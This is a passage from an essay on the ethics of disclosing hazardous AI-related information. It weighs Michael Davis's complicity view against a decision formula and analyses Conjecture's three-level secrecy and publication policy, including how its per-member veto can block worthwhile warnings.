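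Michael Davis's complicity view differs most from the formula when a warning is unlikely to work. In the example, a confidential report has a value of −1 if a regulator has a 1% chance of acting, so under the formula the insider should stay silent. Davis would still require an engineer who is complicit in the wrong to speak. The engineer might refuse the work instead, which would end the complicity but leave the public ignorant. A colleague in another department who merely heard about the problem would have no such duty on Davis's account, though the formula does not distinguish the colleague from the engineer.

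An employee can combine these views with the formula. They can first exclude any option that would wrong someone, such as publishing a weapon recipe, and ask whether anyone has a right to be told. They can then use the formula to rank the remaining options. People will disagree about which acts to exclude, and better estimates won't resolve that disagreement because it is about ethics.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

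An organisation can have options between silence and publication, as Conjecture does in its policy for discoveries that could speed up AI. Only people on a written list may know what a secret project contains. The company may share private information with chosen groups, such as another lab, and public information with anyone. An appointed coordinator knows about every secret and private project and helps decide which category each belongs in.

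Under the policy, a project moves from secret to private to public in steps. A secret project can become private only if the coordinator and everyone on the project agree. Publishing it then requires every member to agree again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders to approve. The policy warns staff to treat anything public as permanently public. If an employee asks to start a project in secret and the coordinator wants to refuse, the coordinator bears the burden of proof.

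Each step is a chance to catch an over-optimistic judgment before the mistake becomes permanent. The outsiders are especially useful because they are less likely to share the views of people who work together every day. But the policy gives every project member a veto. If each member of a six-person team independently had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, somebody would block a worthwhile publication 26% of the time. Conjecture deliberately leaned towards caution, which does the public little harm when it needlessly delays a method of training networks faster, but can do a great deal when it needlessly delays a safety warning.

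The policy also counts it as hazardous to reveal that Conjecture has used, or is merely interested in using, a published technique to train networks faster. A lab with a similar rule for every efficiency gain would have treated the news that Astra used recurrent depth as a dangerous leak, no matter how many papers had described the technique. Such news can be an attention hazard, but the same rule would stop an employee from warning that a lab had adopted a published method that makes its models harder to monitor.

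Conjecture also didn't design these steps for complaints about its own managers. It named its chief executive, Connor Leahy, as the coordinator, and he would also judge whether a leak was intentional. If Leahy were the suspect, the next person in line would decide, possibly with outside reviewers. An employee with a warning about managers could still keep a written list of who knows what, and decide again before telling each wider group. But the coordinator would have to be someone the managers can't dismiss, such as the employee's own lawyer.
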